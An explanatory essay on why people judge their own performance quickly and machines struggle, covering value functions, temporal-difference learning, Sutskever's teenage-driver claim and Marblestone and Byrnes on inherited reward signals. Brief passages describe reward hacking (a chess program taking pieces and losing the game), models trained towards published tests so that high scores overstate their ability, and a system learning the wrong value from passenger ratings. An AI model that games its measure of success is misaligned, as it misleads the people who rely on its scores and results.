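# How people learn to judge their own performance quickly and reliably, and why machines find it hard

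## The claim about learner drivers, and what reward and value functions are

Self-evaluation is a learner's judgement of how well it is doing, made without outside feedback. People show it early in almost any skill. A beginner on the violin can hear that a note is wrong, and a learner driver can often feel that the car is too close to the kerb before the instructor speaks. The nearest counterpart in machine learning is the value function, a learned forecast of how much reward will follow from the present situation. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from reward. Researchers disagree about why people seem to learn good forecasts so quickly and why machines need so much more experience. Much of the recent argument concerns a single example, a teenager learning to drive.

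### The driving claim and its origin

The example took its present form in a conversation between the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later the company Safe Superintelligence. Patel published it on 25 November 2025 as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He observed that a teenager at the wheel gets no ready-made score of the kind that engineers build for a machine. Sutskever took the puzzle to be how such a driver corrects mistakes without an external teacher, and answered that teenagers have their value function, a general sense which in people is "actually very, very robust", with a few exceptions around addiction. They sense at once how badly they are driving and how unsure of themselves they are. They learn fast, and after ten hours, he said, "you're good to go". (Most learners do have a teacher in the next seat, so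 the example is already somewhat idealised.)

Sutskever credited the ten-hour figure to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, whose own figures are higher. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, said people can learn to drive with 15 hours of training without crashing into anything. He said a car using the reinforcement learning of the time would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times before it learned not to. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (Meta AI, 2022) gives about 20 hours for people, compared with millions of simulated trials for the best automated systems. In *Learning From Observation*, an undated short essay, LeCun also says people can drive "fairly safely" after 20 hours, compared with hundreds of thousands of hours for programs that imitate human drivers and millions of hours for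 reinforcement learning. LeCun (2026) still gives 20 hours in his lecture slides, and Patel now uses that figure too.

The figure varies between 10 and 20 hours because it is only a round number for the sake of argument. The contrast with machines holds in every version, but it is now about how much practice they need, not whether they can drive at all. Waymo's cars have covered some 200 million autonomous miles on public roads, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. The teenager has better sample efficiency, which means needing less experience to reach a given level of skill. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay of June 2026, counts the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience as training data too. He still finds that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more.

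LeCun's comparison is about hours of practice. Sutskever added the idea that learners know from the start how the drive is going, and that this knowledge lets them improve. Whether this knowledge counts as a "value function" depends on how that term is defined.

### Reward, return and value

The standard definitions come from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which describes an agent that meets a series of situations, called states, and chooses an action in each. After every action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state. The reward function is the rule or mechanism that produces this number, so it determines how good an outcome or a moment is in itself. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Formally, a policy assigns a probability to each action available in each state.

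An agent that always took the largest immediate reward would often do badly, because an action also decides which situations come next. The theory therefore has the agent maximize its return, the sum of all the rewards still to come. Distant rewards usually count for less in that sum. A discount rate, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every further step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 39 per cent of the same reward on the next step. The value of a state s is then the return that the agent can expect from there:

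V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], starting from s

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the future rewards, and E is the average over all the ways events might unfold while the agent follows its policy. Because value depends on what the driver will do next, the same position on the same road has a higher value with an experienced driver than with a novice.

In their opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto liken rewards to pleasure and pain, and values to a more farsighted judgement of how pleased or displeased we are with the state of things. Values depend on rewards because they are forecasts of future reward. But an agent chooses its actions by value, and values are much harder to determine. The environment supplies rewards directly, whereas the agent must estimate values, and keep re-estimating them, from everything it observes over its lifetime. The critic is the part of a learning system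 that makes these estimates.

### A car drifting towards the kerb

Critics learn from prediction errors. A prediction error is the difference between the value that the learner expected and the reward plus value that it then found. If the agent passes from state s to state s′ and collects reward r on the way, the error is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a short drive gives a reward of 1 for arriving safely and 0 for everything else, including a crash. If γ is 1, a delayed reward counts as much as an immediate one, so the value of a state is the probability of arriving safely from there. The car starts in the centre of its lane, begins to drift, comes close to the kerb and crashes.

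| Step | Value before | Reward | Value after | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred to drifting | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Drifting to near the kerb | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Near the kerb to crash | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

The driver can start learning when the car drifts, well before the crash. The first error, −0.3, occurs as soon as the car leaves the centre of the lane. It is assigned to the steering that caused the drift, so the driver can make that steering less likely next time. If the driver had then steered back, the value would have risen from 0.6 to 0.9, and the resulting error of +0.3 would have strengthened the correction before the trip ended and without anyone commenting. If Sutskever's teenager does have a value function, this is how they would correct themselves without a teacher.

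Sutton (1988), which gave the first formal results for such methods, made the same point about teachers: learning takes place whenever a prediction changes, and ordinary sensory input supplies the examples. The textbook's chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates this with another driver, who leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. After 25 minutes in a traffic jam, the driver expects the journey to take 50. The driver can conclude that 30 minutes was too optimistic before getting home.

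The three errors in the table add up to −0.9, which is the outcome (0) minus the first forecast (0.9). Sutton and Barto prove that this holds generally, with suitable discounting, as long as the estimates stay fixed during the trip. The outcome and the first forecast determine the total error, and the value function determines how it is divided among the moments of the drive. This is one solution to credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome.

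Many systems have no value function and learn from an outcome reward, a single score that arrives only when the task is finished. Sutskever described the procedure to Patel: a model takes thousands of steps towards a solution, and the solution's grade becomes the training signal for every step. Suppose that a safe trip scores 1 and a crash scores 0, that our driver normally arrives safely nine times in ten, and that training compares each trip with this average. After a crash, every action in the trip gets −0.9, including both the drift and the twenty minutes of good steering before it. If the driver instead drifts, recovers by luck and arrives, the drift gets the same credit as the recovery. Over enough trips these errors average out, because good steering is more common in safe drives than in crashes, so the method works, but slowly. Sutton and Barto make a similar objection to methods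 that judge a whole policy by the number of games it wins. When a player wins at tic-tac-toe, these methods give credit even to moves that the player never made.

Chess players do better than this, as Sutskever pointed out. Someone who loses a piece knows straight away that something went wrong, without having to play on to checkmate.

The kerb example, however, uses the values of a driver who already knows that drifting is dangerous, and that knowledge is what most needs explaining. Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe program starts without such knowledge and gives every undecided position a value of 0.5. Suppose a driver also starts with every state at 0.5, and each error moves the estimate halfway to its new target. On the first trip that ends in a crash, the car passes from centred to drifting to near the kerb without any prediction error, because all three states have the same value. The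 crash then produces an error, which lowers the value of being near the kerb to 0.25. On the second such trip, the value of drifting falls to 0.375. Leaving the centre of the lane first produces an error on the third trip, and that error is only −0.125.

Engineers can avoid some of these crashes by passing errors back over several steps at once. But if the only reward comes at the end and every state starts with the same value, a learner cannot discover from reward that kerbs are dangerous until at least one trip has ended. LeCun's machine, which goes over its cliff 10,000 times, is in roughly this position. According to Sutskever, though, the teenager has a useful sense of danger in the first lesson, which must therefore come from something other than crashes at the wheel.

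### Reward, value and self-evaluation

Sutskever moves from a value function to "a general sense" and then to how unconfident the learner is, but these are different things. In the example, reward is the safe arrival, plus anything the body adds on the way, such as fright. Value is the forecast of that reward. Self-evaluation is the driver's own view of how well they are driving, which they might report if asked.

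A driver's value function can forecast a worse outcome even when the driving is faultless, for instance because the road has iced over. To judge their own performance, drivers must work out how much of the danger comes from the road and how much from themselves, but the value function alone gives them a single number for both. Someone may also brake and correct at the right moments, which suggests an accurate value function, and still describe themselves as a far better driver than they are. So a study that asks learners to rate their driving tests their self-evaluation and reveals little about their value functions. Researchers would learn more about those by watching when the learners slow down.

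The conversation also blurs the distinction between reward and value. Sutskever suggests that emotions are "some kind of a value function thing", and then wonders whether hunger counts as one. Sutton and Barto group pleasure and pain with reward, and hunger seems to belong there too. The distinction matters because a person could have an ordinary ability to forecast and exceptionally informative rewards, or the reverse, and in both cases would appear to have a good sense of how things are going.

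"Robust" also has two meanings. A judgement can be robust because it generalizes, meaning that it stays accurate in situations that differ from those of training, such as an unfamiliar road or a heavier car. It can also be robust because it is hard to corrupt, staying sound even when a drug or the learner's own wish for a good score acts on the judgement itself. Sutskever's examples include both kinds of failure. Hunger, which he says guides people badly now that food is abundant, fails to generalize to a new situation, while addiction is a case of corruption.

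In the textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto accept that animals and robots compute rewards inside their own bodies. They still place the computation outside the agent, because reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Addiction looks strange by this standard, because an addict has found a way to do roughly that. Machines can also go wrong with the reward function intact, if it was badly chosen. The same chapter warns against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because the program might find a way to take them and lose the game. Engineers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Skill at judging unfamiliar roads would not protect against it. When Sutskever called the human value function robust, he cited no evidence that it judges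 unfamiliar situations well or that it resists being gamed, and findings that support one may have no bearing on the other.

### Four explanations

There are several explanations for why teenagers sense danger early when learning to drive, and why it is hard to give a machine the same sense. Sutskever thinks that people have a better general way of learning, which shows in recent skills such as mathematics and coding, and that it points to a principle machine learning still lacks. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* summarises the case made by the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who argues that evolution has encoded a rich set of reward signals in the genome, so that a learner gets useful feedback long before any final outcome. LeCun's answer, as Meta AI presented it, is a world model, which learns to predict what will happen next, including after an action, and would let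 a driver foresee hitting the kerb without ever having done so. The LessWrong essay itself attributes much of the gap to prior knowledge, arguing that a teenager has spent nearly two decades learning how the world looks and moves before the first lesson, and has only driving left to learn.

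## The view that people have a better general way of learning

Before offering his own explanation, Sutskever told Patel that evolution may have given people a small amount of extremely useful information. He finds this plausible for sight, hearing and movement, which animals have relied on for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks that at five, when he was keen on cars, he could already recognise them well enough to drive, although a child that age is mostly at home and sees little variety. Robots can also become dexterous after enormous amounts of practice in simulation, but training one in the real world to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person does seemed to him "very out of reach".

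Driving depends mostly on sight and movement, so inherited knowledge might explain much of what a teenager achieves in ten hours. The example therefore gives little support to the idea that people are better at learning in general. To support that idea, Sutskever chose mathematics and programming, skills for which evolution could not have prepared anyone.

### The argument from recent skills

His argument has five steps:

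1. People learn many skills reliably, and from far less experience than machines need.
2. Where a skill mattered to our ancestors for millions of years, inherited knowledge may explain this.
3. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them.
4. People still learn them reliably and from little data.
5. So people probably have a better method of learning, which works on almost any subject.

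Sutskever said that people's success in such recent fields is "more an indication" that they might simply have better machine learning. He first named language alongside mathematics and coding, then relied mainly on mathematics and coding. That was sensible, because people have been talking for far longer than they have been writing proofs, and researchers still disagree about how far evolution prepared them for language.

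Patel pointed out that models already outperform the average person in all three subjects, and asked whether they are also better at learning. The argument depends only on how well they learn. In November 2026 Common Dreams reported, in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*, that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with its model Claude. Nobody had verified the claim. A correct proof would be strong evidence that such models can go beyond what they have practised, since there was no earlier proof to copy, but it would not show how much training Claude needed to get that far.

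### Two students of programming

Sutskever illustrated the difference between people and machines by comparing two imaginary students. One decides to become the best at competitive programming, in which contestants solve set problems against the clock. This student practises for 10,000 hours, works through every available problem, memorises the techniques and ends up among the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student but more extreme, because their developers collect every existing contest problem and then generate variations.

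He was trying to explain why the models of late 2025 scored so well on hard tests but were still unreliable at work. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when asked to fix that, it brings back the first. He suspected that developers choose training tasks with the published tests in mind. If so, high scores would partly reflect practice for those tests and overstate how well a model handles other tasks.

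The example shows persuasively that two candidates with the same mark can differ greatly in ability if one needed a hundred times as much practice, but it is weaker evidence for a special human way of learning. Both students are people, so the difference between them cannot be something that all people have and machines lack. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate. His answer doesn't explain the difference, which may just come from a childhood spent on mathematical puzzles.

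Patel also wondered whether models get their 10,000 hours from pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. People might have an equivalent in childhood or evolution. Sutskever thought pre-training somewhat resembled both, but that the differences were large. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, yet understands it more deeply and would not make the mistakes that models make. He gave no measurements for this, and depth of understanding is hard to measure, though the difference in the amount of text is not in dispute.

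### Simple emotions

Patel and Sutskever discussed a patient who lost their emotions after brain damage and could then hardly make a decision. Patel was struck that something as simple as emotion could be so useful. Sutskever explained this as a trade-off between complexity and robustness, in which complicated mechanisms can be very useful but simple ones are useful in a much wider range of situations. He thinks that human emotions come mostly from our mammal ancestors, with slight adjustments since, and that they still serve us in a very different world because they are simple. For instance, fear of a large object approaching at speed works as well for a lorry as for a charging animal. It would help a driver less if evolution had tied it to the look of one particular predator.

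This is in tension with the argument from recent skills, because emotions are inherited, so Sutskever is describing a simple kind of prior knowledge. He seems to think that whatever people are born with is short and general, and that it helps with programming for the same reason it helps with driving. If so, he is closer than he first appears to Marblestone, who also thinks people inherit signals that guide their learning. They would differ mainly over how many such signals there are and how specialised they have to be.

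### Why a value function would not be enough

In the driving example, Sutskever credited the teenager's self-correction to a value function. A few minutes earlier, he had given value functions a much smaller role. He told Patel that they make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that a learner can do the same things without one, "just more slowly". For example, a single score for each trip would eventually teach a driver not to drift towards the kerb. Sutskever thinks the fundamental fault is instead that models generalize "dramatically worse than people".

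LeCun's comparison is entirely about speed, so a value function that cut the necessary practice a thousandfold would close much of the gap. Generalization is the deeper problem only because it also covers failures that more practice of the same kind would not fix. A self-driving car that has made ten million trips on dry roads may still misjudge ice, and its value function will not necessarily help, because it learned its forecasts on the same dry roads. Someone in a first driving lesson constantly faces unfamiliar situations. If they can still make useful forecasts, they must be carrying over what they learned on foot, on a bicycle or in the passenger seat. On this view, the teenager's good value function results from good generalization.

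Patel asked why models need so much more data than people and why they are so much harder to teach. A junior researcher picks up Sutskever's way of working by talking to him and seeing his code, without graded exercises, but engineers teaching a model have to build a series of tasks whose answers a program can check. Better generalization would help with both problems, because a learner that draws the right lesson from one example needs fewer examples and can manage with vaguer feedback on each.

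### How new are mathematics and programming?

The weakest step in the argument is the third. Evolution cannot have given anyone knowledge of programming, but it may have supplied abilities that programming reuses. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls this neuronal recycling. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for a brain region to have evolved for reading, yet readers of very different scripts use nearly the same small region of the left visual cortex. In *Reading in the Brain* (2009), Dehaene argues that reading takes over tissue that evolved for recognising objects and inherits its quirks. Many children confuse b with d at first, plausibly because the visual system treats mirror images as the same object, which is useful for recognising most things but not for telling letters apart. He makes a similar case for arithmetic, which he thinks builds on older circuits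 for judging quantity and space.

Culture may also have made some subjects easier for people to learn. In *Language as shaped by the brain* (2008), the cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argue that languages have adapted to the people who learn them, because the forms that children pick up easily tend to survive into the next generation. A child's guesses about grammar are therefore often right, because earlier children with similar brains guessed the same way. Something similar could be true of mathematics, where generations of teachers have kept the notations and the order of topics that pupils could follow. Programming languages are a clearer case, since their designers meant people to read them.

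This second explanation has limits. Learners still have to get the substance right, because convenient notation does not make a false theorem true or a faulty program run. Models also train on the same textbooks and code, so culture can explain a human advantage only where that material suits brains better than it suits artificial networks.

The fourth step also needs qualifying. Children learn to walk and talk without lessons, but reading and algebra take years of teaching, and many people never become comfortable with algebra. If people learned mainly through a general method, they should pick up recent skills like these about as easily as ancient ones. That they don't suggests that inherited preparation makes a large difference to speed. People still learn algebra from far less material than a language model sees, so "little data" is a fair comparison with machines, though "reliably" is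 too strong.

Sutskever has a good reply to Dehaene, which is that using an old ability for a new purpose is itself a form of generalization, and one that he says present-day machines do badly. Knowing which piece of cortex people reuse for reading does not explain why the brain can redirect it so successfully. Evidence for recycling therefore does not refute the idea of a general method.

People learn Python without inheriting any knowledge of it, which counts against one version of the evolutionary explanation, in which the genome stores detailed knowledge of each skill that people are good at. This does not show that people have a better method of learning, because broad inherited abilities would produce the same result, and so would the years of experience that every programming student already has. A method of learning and prior knowledge also overlap. When the data leave several answers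 open, a learner has to favour some over others, and a lasting tendency to favour the right ones is a kind of prior knowledge. The disagreement is therefore about how much prior knowledge people have and how closely it is tied to particular tasks. To settle it, researchers would have to compare people and machines that start with similar knowledge, and examples such as mathematics and driving do not provide that comparison.

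### Generalization and human values

Sutskever connects the same weakness to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human goals and values. He suggested to Patel that alignment is difficult because a system's ability to learn human values and its ability to pursue them once learned are both fragile. He then asked whether both are examples of unreliable generalization.

A self-driving car that learns from its passengers' ratings could fail in either way. Passengers want to be safe and also like a smooth ride, and on nearly every trip the same driving provides both, so the ratings fit either value equally well. If the car has learned only that people like smooth rides, it has learned the wrong value, but nobody will notice until a child steps into the road and it brakes too gently. Another car might have learned the right value, putting safety first, and still skid on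 its first icy morning because the braking that kept people safe on dry roads doesn't keep them safe on ice.

Better generalization would clearly help the second car. It is less clear that it would help the first, because the ratings give no reason to prefer safety to smoothness. A learner chooses correctly in such a case only if it already leans towards the interpretation people would want. Even then, understanding a value is different from acting on it. A successful fraudster understands very well what his victims care about, including kinds of victim he has never met. It is also unclear whether better generalization would prevent the kind of corruption seen in addiction.

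Sutskever did not claim that better generalization would solve everything. He asked what would happen if machines generalized much better, and said that such questions were "right now still unanswerable". He also wanted AI systems to care about sentient life, and thought it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest ones. He warned that a sufficiently powerful system that single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal might produce results that people would not like. He also believes that evolution built in people's concern for their social standing, though he cannot identify how. If so, the stability of some human values may be due more to inheritance than to the way people learn.

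### The undisclosed principle and Safe Superintelligence

When Patel asked how to train a machine to learn as people do, Sutskever said that he had many opinions about it, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He believes that a principle exists and that people prove it can be done. People do prove that some physical system can learn this way, but not that it relies on a single principle or would run on affordable computers. Sutskever raised a version of the second doubt himself, saying that human neurons may do more computing than we think. An artificial neuron only adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. If a living neuron does much more than that, part of the human advantage comes from the neurons themselves, and copying the method would take far more computing power than a count of neurons suggests.

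Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. It would be like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at the start and learns each job by doing it. In June 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence to build AI that is both safe and smarter than people, and the company's stated business is research on generalization. The founders promised to avoid distraction by "management overhead or product cycles", the Associated Press reported at the time in *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. In November 2025 Sutskever said the company was trying to find out whether some promising ideas were correct, and that it had made good progress.

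The company's main public statement since then is a joint announcement with the chipmaker NVIDIA, published on 27 July (NVIDIA, 2026). It describes two years of quiet work on "a new research direction" and a tenfold increase in computing power, and quotes Sutskever as saying that the company has research "worthy of scaling up". It does not describe the research or report any results. NVIDIA invested after what it calls rare access to the work, which is some evidence that the work has substance. But NVIDIA also makes the computers that Safe Superintelligence will use, so it is not a disinterested judge.

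A month later, on 26 August, the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in the company, expected it to launch a model by early the following week. Unnamed experts told the newspaper that the model could update its weights, the internal numbers that hold what a network has learned, while reading a document. Models normally keep their weights fixed after training. Sutskever did not comment. The forecasting firm FutureSearch wrote in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) that the rumour had "come to nothing". Its separate forecast, *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), found that by 14 November the company had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in its 29 months.

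Such silence is not unusual among young AI laboratories. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 founded over two years, only slightly more than half of which had published any code. But this silence leaves outsiders unable to check whether Sutskever's principle exists or works.

Confirming the August reports would not have settled the question either. Updating a model's weights while it is in use changes when the model learns, but Sutskever's claim is about how much learners get from each example and how widely they can apply what they learned. A model could update itself after every document and still need thousands of documents to learn what a person learns from one.

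## The view that evolution supplies the reward signals

Adam Marblestone, who runs the organisation Convergent Research and was previously a research scientist on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, agrees that people learn a great deal from very little. He suspects that the brain's advantage comes mostly from its inherited training signals, which vary by brain region and age, rather than from a general principle of learning.

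### Many specific training signals

In an Asterisk essay, Marblestone divides a learning system into three ingredients. The architecture is the layout of the network, the learning rule determines how the network changes after an error, and the training signals determine what counts as an error. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two and neglected the third. In an interview that Patel published as *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone said that machine learning tends to use simple signals, such as a score for predicting the next word. Evolution may instead have produced training signals that resemble a long computer program full of special cases.

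Marblestone first argued for this in a 2016 paper with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*. They proposed that the brain learns by reducing cost functions, which are measures of error, and that these differ between brain areas and change as the brain develops. In their account, reward is only one kind of training signal. A brain area can learn without reward by comparing its predictions with the input that then arrives from the eyes.

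Survival and reproduction come too late for an animal to learn from, so Marblestone thinks evolution added rewards for things that tend to lead to survival. Food and warmth are obvious examples, while play and exploration help only later. He suggests that beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, and that people have signals that draw their attention to faces and voices.

Patel thought this might explain how the genome can make such a difference while holding so little information. The human genome is about 3 gigabytes, and only some of that concerns the brain. That is too little to hold an adult's knowledge, but a reward function can be a single line of code, and a thousand such lines take up hardly any space.

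Marblestone's best physical evidence is a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues. They found a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain. The cortex, the outer sheet that does much of the learning, has fewer types. That makes sense if a learning network can repeat a few kinds of cell, whereas each inborn reaction needs its own wiring. But the deep structures also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, and would need specialised cells for those jobs even if they supplied no reward signals.

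### How an inborn reaction attaches to a learned idea

An inherited signal can respond only to things that inherited circuits can detect, and those circuits can't detect most of what matters to a modern adult. Marblestone relies on a solution to this problem by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the inborn reactions, produces the rewards and changes little during life. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no useful knowledge and learns continuously.

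Marblestone explained the connection between them to Patel with the example of a spider:

1. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, works largely without learning. When something small and dark moves quickly towards the body, it can set off a flinch, which brings negative reward.
2. Meanwhile, the cortex learns to predict what the senses will report. In doing so it develops neurons that respond to spiders in many forms, including the word "spider".
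3. Another group of neurons, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor, takes input from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch. Each time a flinch follows or fails to follow, the prediction improves. Inputs that help with it grow stronger, and the rest fade.
4. The spider neurons are often active just before a flinch, so they become strong inputs. Later, when someone says there is a spider on your back, the predictor responds although you have seen nothing.

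The genome has to specify the flinch, its trigger and a predictor with access to the cortex, but not the idea of a spider or which neurons will represent one. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors. One predicts how rewarding a thought will be, so it is roughly a value function. Others predict particular reactions, such as goosebumps, tears or running away.

Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, argues that a value function is not enough by itself, even though it can also generalize from one spider to another. Suppose someone sees a large spider and shuts their eyes. The inborn detector no longer responds. At first the value function still treats the situation as bad, because it resembles the earlier one. But with the eyes shut no negative reward arrives, so in time the person would learn that a spider is harmless as long as they don't look at it. Byrnes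 therefore proposes that some generalization happens before the reward. The predictor responds to the belief that a spider is nearby, and the Steering Subsystem sends a real negative reward, so the value function's forecast does not change.

This makes learned knowledge part of the reward function. Sutton and Barto keep reward out of the agent's control, but Byrnes's arrangement relaxes that rule so that rewards can respond to dangers no inborn detector could recognise. The drawback is that a mistaken predictor produces mistaken rewards, which is one way to think about a person who panics at a drawing of a spider.

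### The mechanism in a driving lesson

Driving provokes several reactions that evolved long before cars. A blaring horn or a jolt startles the driver, an object that rapidly fills more of the view makes them recoil, a sharp swerve upsets their sense of balance, and a gasp from the instructor embarrasses them. If Byrnes is right, each reaction has its own predictor, which takes input from a cortex that already represents speed, distance and kerbs. The predictor would learn which combinations of these come before the reaction, so the driver would start to feel uneasy while the gap to an obstacle was still closing.

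The kerb example, in which it took two crashes before leaving the centre of the lane produced any prediction error, shows how much practice this could save. Suppose that every state again starts at 0.5, but that coming close to the kerb now frightens the driver, and that the fright counts as a reward of −0.4. The first time the car moves from drifting to near the kerb, even if it never touches it, the error is

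−0.4 + 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.4

Moving the estimate halfway to its new target lowers the value of drifting from 0.5 to 0.3. On the next trip, the driver gets an error of −0.2 when the car leaves the centre of the lane, before it has hit anything.

Much of this training would come before the first driving lesson. Children run into things, fall off bicycles and sit in cars that brake hard, so a teenager's predictors would already respond to many of the dangers of driving. That fits Sutskever's remark that learners sense immediately how badly they are driving.

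The same mechanism implies that this sense of danger is uneven. Following another car too closely on a motorway feels smooth and quiet until the car in front brakes. Looking down at a phone doesn't startle anyone, and a steady 130 kilometres an hour disturbs the balance less than a tight bend at 30. Novices should therefore be better at sensing danger from kerbs and bends than from short following distances, unless someone has taught them about following distance. Fright, like a value function, also doesn't show how much of the danger is the driver's own fault. Embarrassment is closer to self-evaluation, because people feel it about themselves.

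### How genes could specify a desire for social standing

Marblestone thinks Byrnes has explained how evolution could build in the concern for social standing that puzzled Sutskever. Marblestone's example was his fear, during the interview, that LeCun might be listening and object to how he had described LeCun's ideas. The thought made him feel ashamed, even though the genome contains nothing about LeCun, podcasts or machine learning.

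The explanation has the same form as the one for spiders. Fixed circuits detect simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a touch, and perhaps rough signs that the person is friendly or important. Reactions to these signs train predictors. The cortical neurons that help with the prediction become connected to shame and pride. In a scientist, these may include the neurons that represent a famous colleague's opinion.

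If the predictor kept learning all the time, it would stop responding to thoughts about a distant friend, because those thoughts come with no face or voice. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes proposes that the predictor learns only while the fixed circuits detect that someone is there. At other times it still responds but does not change. This would explain why people don't gradually lose their concern for friends they cannot see.

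Byrnes uses the term Approval Reward for the pleasure of impressing people one admires. Because the predictors respond to thoughts, imagining such approval gives a faint version of the same pleasure, which he identifies with pride. He guesses that a person may imagine it 10,000 times a day. If that is roughly right, it helps explain why people evaluate themselves so constantly without being asked. It gives less reason to trust their evaluations, because Approval Reward depends on what admired people would think. For example, a learner driver whose friends like fast driving would feel proud of driving that would fail a test.

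Some of this view has experimental support. In Asterisk, Marblestone cites studies that located circuits for loneliness and mating in the mouse hypothalamus, and circuits for laughter in tickled rats. He also describes a computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), which starts with a crude detector for one object setting another in motion. The model uses this detector to learn what hands look like and then, with the help of a built-in face detector, to work out where people are looking. It shows that a complicated social concept can be learned from a very simple cue, though infants may not learn it that way.

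The predictors in people, the inborn signs of status, and the rule that learning stops when nobody is present are all still conjecture. The location of the predictors in the brain is also uncertain. Marblestone spoke to Patel mainly about the amygdala, while his essay reports Byrnes's prediction that they are in the extended striatum. Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details" and expects that testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

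### Different rewards for different parts of one learner

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* that maximizing reward could by itself produce perception, language and other abilities. Byrnes (2021) responded in *Reward Is Not Enough* with the example of designing a brain for a young bird that has to learn a song. The brain already contains a circuit for judging how good the song sounds, but the bird must also choose between practising and looking for food. If good singing earned a high reward, a bird that sang badly would find practice unrewarding just when it needed it most. Rewarding bad singing would keep the bird practising, but would also teach it to sing badly.

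Rewarding improvement fails when a bird is improving very slowly, because the bird would get little reward even though it should keep practising. Byrnes's solution is to send different signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the notes gets more reward when the song sounds better, and the part that decides how to spend the day gets more reward for practising when the song sounds worse. He says evolution arrived at the same arrangement, citing a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg. Recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, offer some support. According to Duke University's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025), dopamine rose whenever young birds practised, whether or not they hit the notes.

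Learner drivers face the same conflict. A bad turn has to feel bad, or they will not correct it, but if the whole lesson feels bad, they may not come back for another. People who keep practising something they do badly must be getting encouragement from somewhere. For learner drivers, it may be the prospect of going out without their parents.

A second argument is that a brain trained entirely by reward would fall into wishful thinking. Byrnes imagines a camper, Ned, who wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. If this bad experience changed every part of Ned's brain to make a repeat less likely, he would become less keen on camping, which is reasonable. But he would also become less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound, and his visual system would become less likely to classify a dark moving shape as a spider. Both changes would make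 him worse at noticing danger. Perception therefore has to learn from accurate prediction, whether the news is good or bad, and the circuits that calculate reward must not learn to maximize it. People's judgement of their own performance needs the same protection, because otherwise they could most easily feel successful by lowering their standards.

A commenter on *Reward Is Not Enough* objected that separate rewards are only a shortcut. Given a large enough brain and plenty of time, a bird might notice that its singing improves with practice, extrapolate, and decide that the effort was worthwhile. This may be right, but an explanation of fast learning needs a shortcut. A larger brain and more time also wouldn't solve Ned's problem. Byrnes replied that an agent cannot learn from reward that deceiving itself is bad, because successful self-deception brings a high reward by definition. The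 commenter later withdrew most of the objection.

Another reader raised a better objection, that evolution could adjust the strengths of competing signals over millions of birds in a fairly stable environment, but the balance may fail in a new one. The reader's example was people who freeze their credit cards in blocks of ice to stop themselves from spending. This is a problem for any claim that inherited rewards make human judgement robust. For example, a teenager's fears suit falls and collisions at running speed, but may not suit driving a car.

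### How much of the speed do rewards explain?

Marblestone thinks training signals may explain much of why people learn so efficiently, though he calls this a personal hunch. Two informed accounts of the driving example give rewards only a minor role. In the comments on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Byrnes, who supplied the mechanism, maintains that the brain uses an algorithm nobody has yet discovered, which would outperform known ones even with the same amount of data. The post itself attributes the efficiency mainly to prior knowledge.

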